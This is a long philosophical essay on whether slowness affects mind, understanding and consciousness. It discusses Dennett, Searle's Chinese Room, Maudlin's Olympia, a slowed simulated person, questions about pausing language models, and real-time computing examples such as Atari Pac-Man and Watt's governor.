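Block's story is harder for Dennett to answer if an accident kills all the slow beings except one. Nothing that matters to the survivor moves at its pace any more, so it is in much the same position as the slow twin who is halfway through a letter when the world outside returns to its usual pace.

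The survivor seems to have the same abilities as before, but nobody to use them with. Similarly, Marie Smith Jones, the last native speaker of Eyak, who died in Alaska in 2008, still understood the language when there was nobody left to speak it with her. Dennett could agree and say he meant only practical intelligence, but then his point about speed doesn't show whether the survivor still understands its own language.

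### Maudlin and the billion-year computation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three descriptions of Tim Maudlin's position, all based on the same paper. It first lists him among the commentators who share Dennett's concern about the room's slowness, then says in the next paragraph that he disagrees with Dennett, and then groups him with Pinker among those who blame our intuitions. The second description is the most accurate.

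Maudlin (1989) points out in *Computation and Consciousness* that a computer's clock can run as slowly as we like without affecting the structure of the computation. A machine might complete one cycle every thousand years, even lying in pieces between cycles, and take billions of years to finish. A computational theory of consciousness implies that a conscious episode would accompany this process. Maudlin found that "exceedingly odd", but he saw no way to turn its oddness into a rational objection, so he set the issue of slowness aside.

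Maudlin was discussing what he called the sufficiency condition, which says that for any conscious state, such as a toothache, there is some program and some starting data such that any machine is in that state while running that program on that data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports him as concluding that slowness violates no necessary condition on thinking or consciousness. That conclusion is close to the sufficiency condition, because if consciousness needed a certain speed, running the program wouldn't be sufficient. But Maudlin says only that he can't find an objection here, which is weaker than saying there is no minimum speed.

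He also wasn't defending slow minds. He thought the sufficiency condition was false, and he built an imaginary machine called Olympia to show why.

Maudlin starts with an ordinary machine, Klara, which runs the program that supposedly produces a toothache. Klara stores its data in a row of water troughs, with a full trough for one binary digit and an empty trough for the other. Maudlin arranges the troughs in the order Klara visits them on one run. He then replaces Klara with a simple arm that moves from left to right, filling some troughs and emptying others exactly as Klara would have. The arm does the same thing whatever the troughs contain, so it isn't computing anything of interest.

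Next, he attaches many copies of Klara to the troughs, with a block of wood jamming the gears of each. If any trough held the wrong amount of water, a float would move, pull out a block and set one of the copies running. Olympia is the arm plus all this machinery. It would now respond correctly to any data, so it counts as running the program. But on the chosen run every trough holds the right amount of water, so none of the copies moves.

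The computational theory therefore implies that the arm has a toothache when the copies are attached and none when they aren't, although the same things happen in both cases. Maudlin thought this absurd because he assumed that what a system experiences at a given time depends on its physical activity at that time, and that idle machinery adds nothing to that activity. He concluded that running a program can't be what makes something conscious.

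Nearly all the citizens in Block's nation are idle in the same way. Block includes them because a system's organisation depends partly on what it would have done with other inputs. If Maudlin is right, that organisation alone can't explain what the system feels.

In *Conscious Computations*, Hardcastle replied that Maudlin had misunderstood the difference between an algorithm for computing something and the computation itself, and that a computational theory of consciousness was still possible. Maudlin's opinion about slowness doesn't depend on who is right about this, because he gives it before he starts to build Olympia.

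If the objection from slowness had worked, it would have established Maudlin's conclusion in a paragraph, without the troughs and floats. He rejected it anyway, which doesn't prove that it fails, but he can't have done so to protect computational theories of mind. Block had more of a stake in rejecting it, since his counterexample worked only if slowness was irrelevant.

Maudlin did not think that the man in the Chinese Room understands Chinese, either. He imagined a man running the program for a toothache by hand. Nobody supposes that the man's own tooth would hurt. If the program produced any pain, a separate mind would feel it, and Maudlin thought Searle had done nothing to rule out such a mind in the Chinese Room.

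Maudlin disagrees with Dennett less than it sounds, because his remark about slowness concerns consciousness, while Dennett's requirement concerns practical intelligence. Dennett dismissed the idea that a critical speed brings consciousness into being, and Maudlin could find no argument for it, so they nearly agree on that question.

### Visitors who think a thousand times faster

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reverses Block's story with extraterrestrials who think a thousand times faster than we do. A ten-minute chat with one of us would seem to them to last a week. They might film us and speed up the film, and one of their philosophers might object that we couldn't understand anything because no human had ever kept up with them.

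We would know that this philosopher was wrong. You understand the word "hamburger" today, and the arrival of a spaceship wouldn't change anything in your head or in your dealings with hamburgers. So you would still understand the word tomorrow, however slow you seemed to the visitors.

This argument is stronger than the one about time-lapse beings, because we don't have to take the slow creatures' intelligence on trust. It shows that being far slower than other speakers doesn't prevent anyone from understanding a language. But it doesn't count against the absolute-speed claim, since we might be well above the minimum speed. It also doesn't refute Dennett, as long as our surroundings stay as they are.

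Suppose the visitors settle here and run everything at their own pace. Shops open for half a minute a day, and monthly bills fall due about every 45 minutes. We would be very bad at looking after ourselves, and by Dennett's practical standard we would have become much less intelligent. But we would understand the word "bill" as well as before.

Searle could accept all this. He thinks we understand English because our brains have the right causal powers, and the visitors' arrival wouldn't affect those powers. The story removes a bad reason for denying that the Chinese Room understands Chinese, but gives no reason to think it does.

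### Intelligent at what?

Dennett's best reply to these cases is that intelligence comes in degrees and is relative to a task. His phrase "practically intelligent" already suggests this. We should ask what the slow beings can work out in time, rather than whether they are intelligent. The figures below are rough guesses at how long a person needs to work out what to do, multiplied or divided by a thousand for the other two.

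| Task | Time available | A thousand times slower | A person | A thousand times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide which way to dodge a bullet fired from 100 metres | 0.1 seconds | 3 minutes: too late | 0.2 seconds: too late | 0.0002 seconds: in time |
| Decide where to put a hand to catch a falling cup | 0.45 seconds | 5 minutes: too late | 0.3 seconds: in time | 0.0003 seconds: in time |
| Answer a spoken question | 10 seconds | 33 minutes: too late | 2 seconds: in time | 0.002 seconds: in time |
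| Choose a move in chess by post | 10 days | 7 days: in time | 10 minutes: in time | 0.6 seconds: in time |

The reply handles several difficult examples well. The slow beings talk to each other very well but can't catch cups. We can do both but can't dodge bullets, and nobody concludes from this that we have no minds. When the visitors take over the shops, the tasks that matter to us change, so our practical intelligence falls even though our brains haven't changed. The reply also avoids the charge of chauvinism, because it doesn't treat human pace as special.

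But this weakens Dennett's use of speed to explain why we may call a fast machine a mind but not its slow twin. If speed only determines which tasks a machine can finish in time, the fast twin can do more than the slow one, but we have no obvious place to draw a line between a mind and something that isn't one. People are also fast enough for some tasks and too slow for others, such as dodging bullets.

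The Chinese Room also does well by this standard, since Searle set no deadline for its answers. If the correspondents are patient enough, the room's intelligence depends only on how good its answers are. Dennett would need to argue that answering letters is the wrong task to judge it by, and the point about degrees doesn't help him show that.

Understanding doesn't seem to depend on deadlines in the same way. If someone shouts "Duck!" and you work out what they mean just after the ball hits you, you have still understood the warning, though too slowly to avoid the ball.

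## A simulated person who is slowed, paused and restarted

Block's slow beings had to live in our universe, where cups fall too fast for them to catch. A computer simulation can slow a person and her surroundings together. Suppose a computer simulates a woman called Ruth, neuron by neuron, along with her village, and nothing from outside reaches the village. The simulation runs at a thousandth of real-time speed, so the four minutes Ruth spends boiling an egg take nearly three days of our time.

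Philosophers disagree about whether Ruth would be conscious at any speed. Slowing the computer raises the narrower question of whether, assuming she is conscious at full speed, she would still be conscious at a thousandth of it.

### Why Ruth can't tell

Salom (2020), in *The hard problem and the measurement problem*, states as a lemma that a computer running a closed simulation with conscious agents in it can be as slow as you like. He reasons that the agents can judge the passage of time only by comparing events in their own world, and those events all slow down together.

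Like any other computation, the simulation is a run of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Suppose that step k takes τₖ seconds of our time. After n steps we have waited

τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ

seconds, but the state sₙ depends only on s₀ and the program. The kitchen clock, Ruth's pulse and her memory of putting the egg on are all parts of that state, so they are the same whatever the τs are. If she times a falling stone by her pulse, the fall and the heartbeats both take a thousand times as long, and she counts the same number of beats. We could even speed the computer up and slow it down at random without disturbing her four minutes.

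This works only if the simulation is closed to information from outside. Many ordinary programs read the clock of the computer they run on, or get the time over a network. If Ruth's kitchen had a clock connected to ours, she would see its second hand go round about seventeen times a second. A screen that lets us watch the village makes no difference to her, because it only sends information out.

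Ruth's failure to notice the slowing doesn't prove that her experience survives it, because she would still say that the egg took four minutes if the slowing had ended her experience. To rule this out, Salom relies on an earlier step in his argument, the claim that if two agents behave alike, including in what they report about their feelings, then either both are conscious or neither is. He thinks that anyone who believes classical physics can explain consciousness has to accept this claim, though he names Searle as a likely exception.

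Salom uses the lemma, which ties slow simulations to fast ones, to cast doubt on simulated minds at either speed. He replaces the computer with a wooden mechanism that reads and writes Xs and Os in the sand of a long beach. A million of the symbols form a crude picture of the simulated world. The picture might change once every thousand years, advancing the story by a tenth of a second, so a simulated minute would take 600,000 years. If the fast computer could contain an android that feels pain when a door shuts on its finger, so could the beach. He then argues, in further steps, that merely copying out the right symbols would have to produce the pain as well. He thinks the best way to avoid this conclusion is to give up his starting assumption that classical physics can explain consciousness.

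### The invariance argument

Someone who thinks that Ruth is conscious at full speed can argue that she stays conscious when we slow her down:

1. Slowing the computer doesn't change the order of its states, or how it would have gone on if something had altered one of them.
2. Those states determine everything Ruth says, remembers and judges, including her judgement of how long the egg took.
3. So if slowing dimmed or removed her experience, it would do so without changing any of her thoughts.
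4. Experience can't change that much while every thought stays the same.
5. So slowing leaves her experience as it was.

The second half of premise 1 matters because a recording also keeps the states in order. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) describe a machine with an input and two memory cells, x and y. At each step x takes y's old value, and y takes x's old value, flipped if the input is 1. If x starts at 0, y starts at 1 and the input stays at 0, x goes 0, 1, 0, 1. If we set y to 0 at the start instead, x stays at 0. Changing y has the same effect whether the machine runs at a billion steps a second or one step a century. A recording of the first run would show 0, 1, 0, 1 whatever we did to it, which is why Kanai and Ma deny that a recording has the same organisation as the machine.

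Premise 2 is ambiguous. "Judgement" could mean whatever state leads Ruth to say "four minutes", and even a critic can agree that the slow computer has such a state. The argument then depends almost entirely on premise 4. If "judgement" means a conscious judgement, the premise assumes that Ruth is still conscious, which is what the argument is meant to prove.

Critics of computational functionalism usually reject the argument at this point. Searle already accepts, in his robot zombie example, that a system can give the right reports without having experience. For him, Ruth's reports at a thousandth of normal speed are no better evidence of experience than her reports at full speed.

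The reply is more awkward for someone who thinks that Ruth is conscious at full speed but not when she runs slowly. Suppose we slow the computer halfway through her headache and restore its speed before the headache ends. Ruth says that the headache never let up. On the critic's view, she had no headache while the computer ran slowly. People do misremember pain, but usually because something went wrong in how their brains stored it. Nothing has gone wrong in Ruth's memory, and the critic has to say that it would have been exactly the same whether or not she felt the pain throughout.

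Kanai and Ma state the invariance argument as a conditional. If a system's conscious properties depend only on its own causal and computational organisation, then anything that really has the same organisation has the same conscious properties. They conclude that anyone who denies consciousness to a simulation has to name a relevant structure that it lacks. In Ruth's case, an obvious candidate is the physical duration of each step. Their formal results can't rule this out, because they cover only systems that move in discrete steps and don't assign a step any length in seconds.

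Even if duration matters to consciousness, a computer that ran at the right pace could still be conscious. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) classifies objections to digital consciousness by how much they would rule out. Campero and colleagues think that counting timing as part of a computation, as Ritchie and Klein do, conflicts with the strict definition of computational functionalism but not with its general idea. But a theorist who counts timing this way still has to explain what it contributes, given that it makes no difference to anything Ruth thinks.

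### A telephone in the village

Dennett's test of intelligence is whether a creature keeps up with its surroundings. Ruth passes it as easily as she would at full speed, because the computer slows her surroundings along with her. If she knocks a cup off the table, she still has time to catch it.

One could object that a simulated cup isn't a cup, but the cups Ruth has to deal with are simulated. Kanai and Ma answer a similar objection by saying that simulated water doesn't make the computer wet but may make a simulated body float.

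Suppose we connect a telephone between the village and our world. We ask Ruth a question that takes ten seconds to say, and she hears a click lasting a hundredth of a second. If we slow the question down enough for her to follow it, her answer still comes far too late for a conversation. She therefore fails Dennett's test in conversation with us, though she still passes it in her own kitchen.

Our impatience doesn't affect Ruth's grasp of the word "egg", any more than the arrival of faster visitors would affect our grasp of "hamburger". Her case distinguishes keeping up with us from keeping up with her own world. This distinction is easy to miss in the Chinese Room because we meet the room only as outsiders waiting for its answers. A room that is far too slow for us might contain someone who keeps up with her own world. Searle's room, as he describes it, contains no such world, so Ruth's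 case doesn't show that the room understands Chinese, but it does show that the delay we experience is poor evidence against its understanding.

### Turning down the knob

Suber's knob turns down the speed of a brain's signals. In a living brain, slowing only the signals could also change which nerve cells fire. Electric charge would still leak out of the cells at its usual rate, so signals that normally combine to make a cell fire might arrive too far apart to do so. Suber therefore also considered slowing time itself, so that everything else about the brain stayed constant. Slowing the computer's clock has this effect for Ruth, because it slows every part of the simulation equally.

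Suber likened a fading mind to a dimming light bulb, and a mind that cuts out to an engine that stalls below a certain rate. If Ruth's experience dims like the bulb, she will still say that the kitchen is as bright as ever, because the program produces the same words at every setting. If it cuts out like the engine, it must do so at some particular rate. Suber asked whether that rate would be a new constant of nature or would depend on something physical, such as the distance between the parts that exchange signals. If it depended on distance, a technician could end Ruth's experience by moving two cabinets further apart, without changing anything she says.

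David Chalmers defended computational functionalism with a related case, in which chips gradually replace someone's neurons while the brain's organisation stays the same. Campero and colleagues report an objection by the philosopher Rosa Cao, who doubts that any chip could do everything a neuron does, because a neuron's work depends so closely on its chemistry. Slowing Ruth avoids this problem because the machine and program stay the same and only the clock speed changes. Cao's objection would apply to the earlier assumption that a computer could reproduce what Ruth's neurons do.

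Suber defended the case of a mind that is only slowed by pointing out that signals take time to pass between neurons, yet we don't experience our thoughts as jerky. This may not be only because the delays are short. If a mind consists of these exchanges, it may be unable to feel the gaps between them, just as a fingertip can't feel the empty space in its own atoms. Longer gaps would then make no difference. Suber also compared the mind to a film. Viewers watching one frame a second see the gaps because their eyes are fast enough, but it hardly makes sense to ask whether the characters notice them.

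The comparison answers the worry that a slow mind would feel slow or jerky to itself. But it doesn't show that a slow mind is possible, because if very slow exchanges produced no mind, nobody would notice the gaps either.

### One second on, 999 seconds off

Suber also asked whether an intelligent machine would notice anything unusual if we repeatedly switched it off for a while and then on for the same length of time, and made the gaps long enough.

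Ruth wouldn't notice the gap. Her first state after it is the one that would have come next anyway, so she answers "no" whether we stopped the computer for a second or a century. People usually know they have been unconscious because they wake in a different state, groggy or with a dry mouth, but Ruth resumes in the middle of the same word. We therefore can't use her answer to decide whether she felt anything during the gap, and Suber wondered whether asking her was like expecting someone to experience being dead.

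Switching also raises a problem for the absolute-speed claim, that there is no consciousness below some fixed rate. Suppose we run the computer at full speed for one second, stop it for 999 seconds, and repeat. Ruth's average speed is a thousandth of normal, but during each second of running, the computer does exactly what it would do if we never stopped it. Salom argues that an experience doesn't depend on what happens to the system afterwards, since smashing a brain with a hammer can't undo the pleasure it felt five minutes earlier. If he is right, and a second of running at full speed gives Ruth a second of experience, then stopping the computer afterwards can't take that experience away, so a low average speed doesn't rule out consciousness.

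We can then shorten the bursts to a thousandth of a second, with gaps of 0.999 seconds. The average speed stays the same, but each burst may be too short to contain an experience. Someone who believes in a minimum speed can reply that experience needs a certain length of uninterrupted running. A chip with a very slow clock would fail this requirement. Its transistors switch in a tiny fraction of a second after each tick and then wait for the next one, so its slowness consists almost entirely of gaps. The wooden mechanism on Salom's beach could instead be slow while moving continuously, taking years over each symbol.

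### A pause of a thousand years

In a 2024 draft, the philosopher Derek Shiller asked what happens if we pause a computation midway through an experience and leave it for 1,000 years. Does the experience stretch over the whole period, or does the subject feel nothing in between? He also asked whether a machine whose clock ticks once in a thousand years, and which sits motionless for centuries at a time, has periodic experiences. Campero and colleagues, who include Shiller, quote these questions.

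Suppose Ruth is listening to a church bell when we stop the computer for a thousand years. Her experience might stretch, so that she hears the bell the whole time, or she might experience nothing during the pause. Either way, she will remember a single ordinary stroke. The question would be urgent if we had stopped her in the middle of a toothache, because we would have either tortured her for a thousand years or done her no more harm than a dreamless sleep.

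A computational functionalist would more naturally say that the simulated person experiences nothing during the pause. On that view, experience depends on carrying out the computation, and the paused computer isn't doing so. Saying that the experience stretches across the pause would require a stored state to sustain an experience by itself, whereas functionalists normally hold that the changes from one state to the next sustain it.

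The slow clock is harder because a single tick changes very little. One step of Ruth's simulation might update a single number belonging to one neuron, and it would be odd to say that each update gives her a flash of experience. Her hearing of the bell is spread over a vast number of steps, as a tune is spread over its notes. A church organ in Halberstadt, Germany, began playing a piece by John Cage in 2001 and should finish in 2640. No visitor can hear the piece as music, since a single chord may last for years. Suber made a similar point about a book read at one word a year, and thought we might fail to follow it only because our brains are suited to a different pace. A listener who had slowed down with the organ might be able to follow the Cage. Ruth has slowed down with her own thoughts, so she is more like that listener than like the visitors.

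### A program in a drawer

If Ruth's experience survives at a thousandth of normal speed and at a millionth, we might expect it to survive at zero speed. Suber asked whether even an intelligent program on a disk in a drawer could have "instantaneous sentience". He also considered a copy of a machine's memory made partway through a run. The copy is a pattern of bits, which we can read as one very large number, and it is hard to believe that a number is conscious.

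Going from very slow to stopped is a bigger step than it looks. At r steps a second, Ruth's next state arrives after 1/r seconds. The wait grows as r shrinks, but it always ends, so she eventually eats her egg. At r = 0 the next state never arrives, and she never eats it. A functionalist who thinks that minds depend on one state leading to another can consistently hold that Ruth has a mind at any speed above zero but not at zero.

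Suber's own comparison with speed at an instant supports this. A car can be doing 50 kilometres an hour at noon, but only because of where it is just before and just after. A sharp photograph taken at noon might look the same as one of the car parked. If it makes sense to say that Ruth is conscious at an instant, that would be an instant in a running simulation, and the disk in the drawer is more like the photograph.

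The case is harder if someone simply writes out all of Ruth's states in order. Campero and colleagues mention an algorithm written on a wall, which preserves the order of the steps as well as a running computer does. If order were enough for experience, the wall would be conscious too, and the invariance argument would prove too much. Functionalists can answer that the states on the wall don't produce one another. Erasing one symbol leaves the rest unchanged, whereas changing one state of a running simulation alters the states that follow.

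On that answer, a mind requires physical causation, and a critic can ask why it should matter that one state causes the next but not how long it takes. The functionalist's best reply is that the causal links determine what Ruth would think if something changed, while the delay has no effect on this. This reply again depends on the premise that experience can't vary independently of thought, which critics reject.

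In 1989 Suber considered whether large numbers might be as intelligent as minds if experience is only syntax. In a correction he added in 2000, he wrote that large numbers would be that intelligent if they came with their own rules for being read as programs, but that they don't.

### Between one word and the next

Real computers routinely pause and resume programs. In *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, the later version of his draft, Shiller (2025) points out that the chips running a language model often interweave the computations for many chat responses. If each computation would produce a mind when run alone, it isn't clear what they would produce when interwoven. Shiller finds two coherent answers, that many minds can share the hardware or that at most one can exist there, and doesn't know how to choose between them.

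Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, asks what pauses would imply about a language model's experience, if it had any. A language model produces each token by a separate computation. We can pause it between turns of a conversation, between tokens, or partway through computing a token, for as long as we like, without changing what it eventually writes. A brain has to keep pace with the world. If we could pause a child in the middle of catching a ball, the ball would keep moving and the child would miss it.

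If a language model had experiences, they might seem to be confined to one token at a time. William James compared a consciousness confined to the present moment to a glow-worm's spark, which lights up the point it covers and leaves everything else dark. But he thought each moment of ordinary human experience includes a sense of what has just happened and what is about to happen.

Shanahan thinks we should resist the inference. A language model computes each token from the conversation so far, and its whole task is to predict what follows. Nothing in its design prevents its "experience of the present", if we choose to speak of one, from including awareness of the recent past and the near future. Ruth's case supports him. We can interrupt her between any two steps, yet if she is conscious at all, she hears the end of a sentence with the beginning still in mind. So from the fact that a system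 can be interrupted, we can learn how it is implemented, but very little about how much time its experience takes in.

He also doubts that further research would confirm one of two competing hypotheses. We might come to call such systems conscious and still decide that questions about how they experience time don't apply to them. He offers his own suggestions as images that ought to seem right, and doesn't claim to have discovered what it is like to be a language model.

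In one of these images, Shanahan compares experience to a string of beads. An animal moves through a world of continuous paths and surfaces, so each moment of its experience closely resembles the last, like matching pearls. A language model receives a sequence of tokens, none of which resembles the one before, and he likens its putative experience to a necklace of randomly assorted colours. He thinks this experience wouldn't include change as we know it, because we notice change only against a stable background. This seems to depend more on the model's inputs than on the pauses, since a model that received smooth video would have successive moments that resembled each other. He also imagines a self that belongs to a single conversation, which flickers into existence with each exchange and lies dormant while the user is away.

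Shanahan was writing about chatbots of early 2024, and he deliberately left out tools and extended reasoning. Many current systems use tools to act on things that change by themselves. If we suspend one for an hour while it is following a live auction, the price will have changed when it resumes, and it will write something different as a result. The pause leaves the output unchanged only if everything the system depends on stays the same until it resumes.

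### How long does a slow headache last?

So far we have measured Ruth's life by two clocks, ours and the one in her kitchen. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), argue that the difference between two such clocks could matter morally. They imagine a conscious "upload", a program copied from a human brain, that runs a thousand times faster than the original. One second of our time is about 17 minutes for the upload. If someone drops a mug, the upload can finish the morning newspaper and send a few emails before the mug lands.

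They call this a change in the subjective rate of time, and they distinguish it from a mistake about how much time has passed. A stimulant may make an hour seem longer by making someone's thoughts race, but it probably doesn't much change the speed of the brain's basic operations. Similarly, if Ruth is bored, she may guess that the egg has been boiling for ten minutes when her kitchen clock shows four. She would make the same mistake at any computer speed.

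Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose a Principle of Subjective Rate of Time, under which we should count the subjective duration of an experience when its duration matters morally in itself. They say they are formulating the principle, not arguing for it. In one of their examples, a fast upload receives a four-year prison sentence. If the sentence were measured by our calendar, the upload would experience 4,000 years in prison, while Ruth, serving the same sentence, would experience a day and a half.

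Suppose Ruth has a headache that lasts an hour by her kitchen clock and nearly six weeks by our calendar. According to the principle, it is no worse than anyone else's one-hour headache. Six weeks of pain is worse than an hour of it if other things are equal, but Ruth's pain unfolds a thousand times more slowly. Someone who preferred to count calendar time would dispute whether the slower pace makes up for the extra length.

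The principle also assumes that slowing changes only the rate of an experience. If Suber's knob also dimmed her experience, Ruth's headache would hurt less than she said it did, and counting her subjective minutes would overstate how bad it was. If the knob only slows her, a doctor should treat a living patient with the same headache before Ruth, because she would feel only 3.6 more seconds of pain for each extra hour she waited.

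## Computers that have to act on time

We can slow Ruth's computer a thousandfold without spoiling her egg because nothing in her village depends on a clock outside it. Many computers that people rely on have to keep time with the world outside them. A pacemaker slowed a thousandfold would stimulate the heart about once every seventeen minutes, and the patient would die even though the pacemaker carried out all its instructions in the right order.

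Engineers call such a computer an embedded system because it sits inside a larger device and has to work in step with things that don't wait for it. In most computing, a result is correct if it is the right answer. In real-time computing, it also has to arrive at the right time. Ritchie and Klein argue that correct timing can therefore be part of the computing task itself. They describe three types of deadline:

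- A hard deadline is one where lateness means that the whole system has failed. An airbag controller has a few hundredths of a second to respond to a crash.
- A firm deadline is one where a late result is useless but an occasional miss is acceptable. A video call can lose a frame now and then.
- A soft deadline is one where a late result is worth less the later it comes. A weather app that takes ten seconds to load is irritating, but it still tells you whether to take an umbrella.

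### Pac-Man on a slow console

Ritchie and Klein's main example is Atari's version of the arcade game Pac-Man for its 2600 home console. Critics disliked it, partly for its looks. The round dots that Pac-Man eats in the arcade had become rectangles because of a shortage of time.

The televisions of the day drew pictures with a beam of electrons that swept across the screen line by line, starting a new line every 63.6 microseconds (millionths of a second). The arcade machine had special memory for its pictures. The Atari had none, so its processor had to supply the contents of each line just ahead of the beam. It ran at about 1.19 million cycles a second, which gave it

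1,190,000 × 0.0000636 ≈ 76 cycles

for each line, enough for about 25 simple instructions.

*Stella Programmer's Guide* (Wright, 1979), a manual for the console, explains how programmers could use this time. The beam goes through 262 lines for each picture, but only 192 of them show anything. The other 70 leave 70 × 76 = 5,320 cycles for everything else, such as moving the characters and updating the score.

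The display chip made the dots awkward to draw. It held a pattern of twenty blocks for the left half of a line, and could either repeat or mirror that pattern on the right. Once Pac-Man had eaten a dot on one side only, the two halves no longer matched, and the program had to change the pattern while the beam was partway across the screen.

Suppose the chip is repeating the pattern. The beam finishes drawing the eight blocks just left of the middle of the screen 41.3 microseconds after the line begins, and it reaches their copies at the right-hand edge at 54.8 microseconds. The program has to replace the eight blocks between those two moments. Suppose the instruction that replaces them finishes 57 cycles into the line. We can now change the processor's speed without changing the television or the display chip.

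| Processor speed | When the instruction finishes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 95.5 microseconds | Too late: the beam is halfway through the next line |
| Normal | 47.8 microseconds | Each side shows its own dots |
| Double | 23.9 microseconds | Too early: the right-hand dots appear on the left as well |

The half-speed processor would also fall behind on the whole picture. In the time it took to carry out its instructions for 192 lines, the beam would draw 384, but the television needs a new picture every 262 lines. The screen would show a rolling, scrambled picture, even though the processor had carried out the same instructions in the same order.

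The double-speed processor also fails, which is why Ritchie and Klein insist that real-time computing requires accurate and predictable timing, not just speed. Atari's designers included a command that stopped the processor until the beam reached the end of its line.

If we slowed the television and the display chip to half speed along with the processor, the game would still work, only more slowly. The beam sets the deadline, so even in this example speed matters relative to something else. Ritchie and Klein say that real-time computing is sensitive to the absolute time of each operation, but they don't support the absolute-speed claim, that minds need some fixed minimum speed.

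### Is a late answer a wrong answer?

A defender of the timeless view could say that the half-speed console computes the right thing and only its hardware is unsuitable. Ritchie and Klein reply that the deadlines are part of what we are trying to explain. Describing the rules of Pac-Man doesn't explain how the Atari manages to play it, and neither does a program that would produce the right picture too late.

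We would still have to explain how the console delivers the right pattern on time, picture after picture, even if their opponent treated the deadline as part of the output. The machine's task would then be to produce a pair, the pattern and the time at which it is due. Like a sum, this pair is correct regardless of when the machine produces it. A machine could correctly calculate that a pattern is due at 47.8 microseconds and still deliver it at 95.5.

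Ritchie and Klein distinguish timing from cost and beauty, which engineers also care about. They argue that a late result in a real-time system is an error, whereas an adding machine can be ugly and overpriced and still add correctly. They borrow an example from the neuroscientist David Marr, who said that to explain what a cash register does, we have to say why it adds. An aircraft's automatic landing system also adds numbers, but for a different reason. A two-second delay at a cash register makes the customer wait, while a landing airliner travels about 140 metres in that time.

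These replies establish that some computing tasks include deadlines, but it doesn't follow that the half-speed console is running a different program. Most programmers would say that it runs the same program and fails at its task. "Program" can mean a list of instructions or the job that the instructions are supposed to do, and a machine that finishes too late has followed the instructions without doing the job.

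### What becomes of the slow twin

Dennett said that his two machines run the same program, one of them a million times more slowly. That is true if a program is just a list of instructions. But if timing is part of the program, the slow machine isn't running the same program as the fast one, just as the half-speed console isn't playing Pac-Man.

The second description helps Dennett because it implies that the slow twin is not doing the right computation. A functionalist can then deny the twin a mind without requiring anything beyond computation. Dennett suggested this reading himself, just before his comparison with missile defence.

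Searle assumes that the man in the room carries out the same computation as the computer. This assumption is false if the computer's task has deadlines that the man can't meet.

In return, functionalists would have to limit their usual claim that computation is medium-independent, meaning that it doesn't matter what a machine is made of as long as its states follow one another correctly. Ritchie and Klein deny this for real-time tasks, though they accept that different materials could do the same job. They compare such a task to lifting the valves in an engine. "Valve lifter" describes a function and doesn't mention steel, but any part that can do the job in a working engine will have some structure in common with a camshaft. On this view, Searle's beer cans and string couldn't be a human mind for the same practical reason that string would work poorly as a camshaft.

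### Does a conversation have deadlines?

All this helps Dennett against Searle only if the room's task has deadlines. Drawing a maze on a television and steering a body both have deadlines, but Searle's man answers written questions, which need not have any.

People reply to each other quickly in conversation. The linguist Tanya Stivers and her colleagues compared ten languages in 2009 and found that people answered yes-or-no questions after an average gap of about a fifth of a second. Speakers normally need longer than that to prepare a single word, so they must start working out their answer before the question ends. A listener with unlimited time could wait for the whole sentence. The need to reply quickly therefore affects how people process language as well as when they reply, just as the television beam affected how Atari's programmers wrote Pac-Man.

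Timing can also carry meaning. If you ask a friend to help you move house and she pauses for two seconds before saying "sure", you may think she is reluctant and ask someone else. A machine that paused for two seconds before every answer would keep giving the impression of reluctance by accident.

Still, most deadlines in conversation are soft. A slow reply is awkward, but we usually forgive it. Some deadlines are firm. If a passenger asks whether this is her stop and the answer comes after the train doors have closed, the answer is useless, but it may be true, and the person who gave it understood the question.

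Letters allow far more time, but the man working a small language model by hand would take about 30,000 years to write a short reply, and his correspondent would die before he finished. Even that delay doesn't show a lack of understanding, either. The mathematician Andrew Wiles published his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995, more than three and a half centuries after Fermat stated it, and he plainly understood the problem.

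So the argument from deadlines is fairly strong for a robot and for some uses of speech. It is weak for the written exchange Searle described, where lateness can make an answer impolite or useless but not wrong.

### The steam-engine governor

More radical critics think computation is the wrong model of the mind, largely because of time. The philosopher Tim van Gelder made their case in his 1995 paper "What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?", using a device that James Watt adapted in the eighteenth century to keep a steam engine running at a steady speed.

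One way to control the engine would be to follow an algorithm: measure the speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate how far to move the steam valve, move it, and start again. Watt's governor works differently. The engine turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a metal ball. As the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and begin to close the valve. As it slows down, they sink and open the valve again. Van Gelder gives this equation for the arms:

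θ″ = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − rθ′

Here θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, θ′ is how quickly that angle is changing, and θ″ is its acceleration. The engine's speed is ω, n reflects the gearing between engine and spindle, g is the strength of gravity, l is the length of the arms, and r represents friction at the hinges. The first term pushes the arms out, the second pulls them down, and the third damps their movement. When the arms settle at an angle, θ′ and θ″ are zero, which leaves

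cos θ = g / (l(nω)²).

A spindle turning once a second holds half-metre arms at about 60 degrees. If a heavier load slows the spindle to 0.9 turns a second, the arms sink towards 52 degrees and the engine gets more steam.

Van Gelder stressed that the arms and the engine affect each other continuously. The governor has no separate stages of measuring and calculating, and he denied that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed in any useful sense. He thought that brains, bodies and their surroundings might influence one another in the same way, so we should describe thinking with equations for change over time. *The Place of Time in Cognition* (Weiskopf, 2004) describes van Gelder and his colleagues' complaint about computational models. Such models move from one discrete state to the next, and need extra assumptions about how long each step takes. The critics said that these models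 omit the obvious fact that cognitive processes "always unfold in real time."

Slowing the governor down also has a very different effect from slowing a computer down. With half-metre arms, the equation gives an angle above zero only if the spindle makes at least 0.7 turns a second. Below that speed the arms hang straight down, so a governor turning a thousand times too slowly doesn't govern at all. Speed therefore affects more than delay here, unlike in the comparison between computers and light.

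Van Gelder's 1998 defence of the dynamical view includes an example from the human body, which Scott Kelso and his colleagues studied. Move both index fingers to the left and then both to the right, like windscreen wipers, and gradually speed up. At some point the fingers will switch to moving in and out as mirror images. Kelso's group described this with an equation for φ, the difference between the positions that the two fingers have reached in their cycles:

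φ′ = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

The mirror-image movement has φ = 0, and the windscreen-wiper movement has φ = π, which is half a cycle apart. The windscreen-wiper movement is stable only while b is more than a quarter of a. As the fingers speed up, b becomes smaller relative to a, so above a certain speed only the mirror-image movement is stable.

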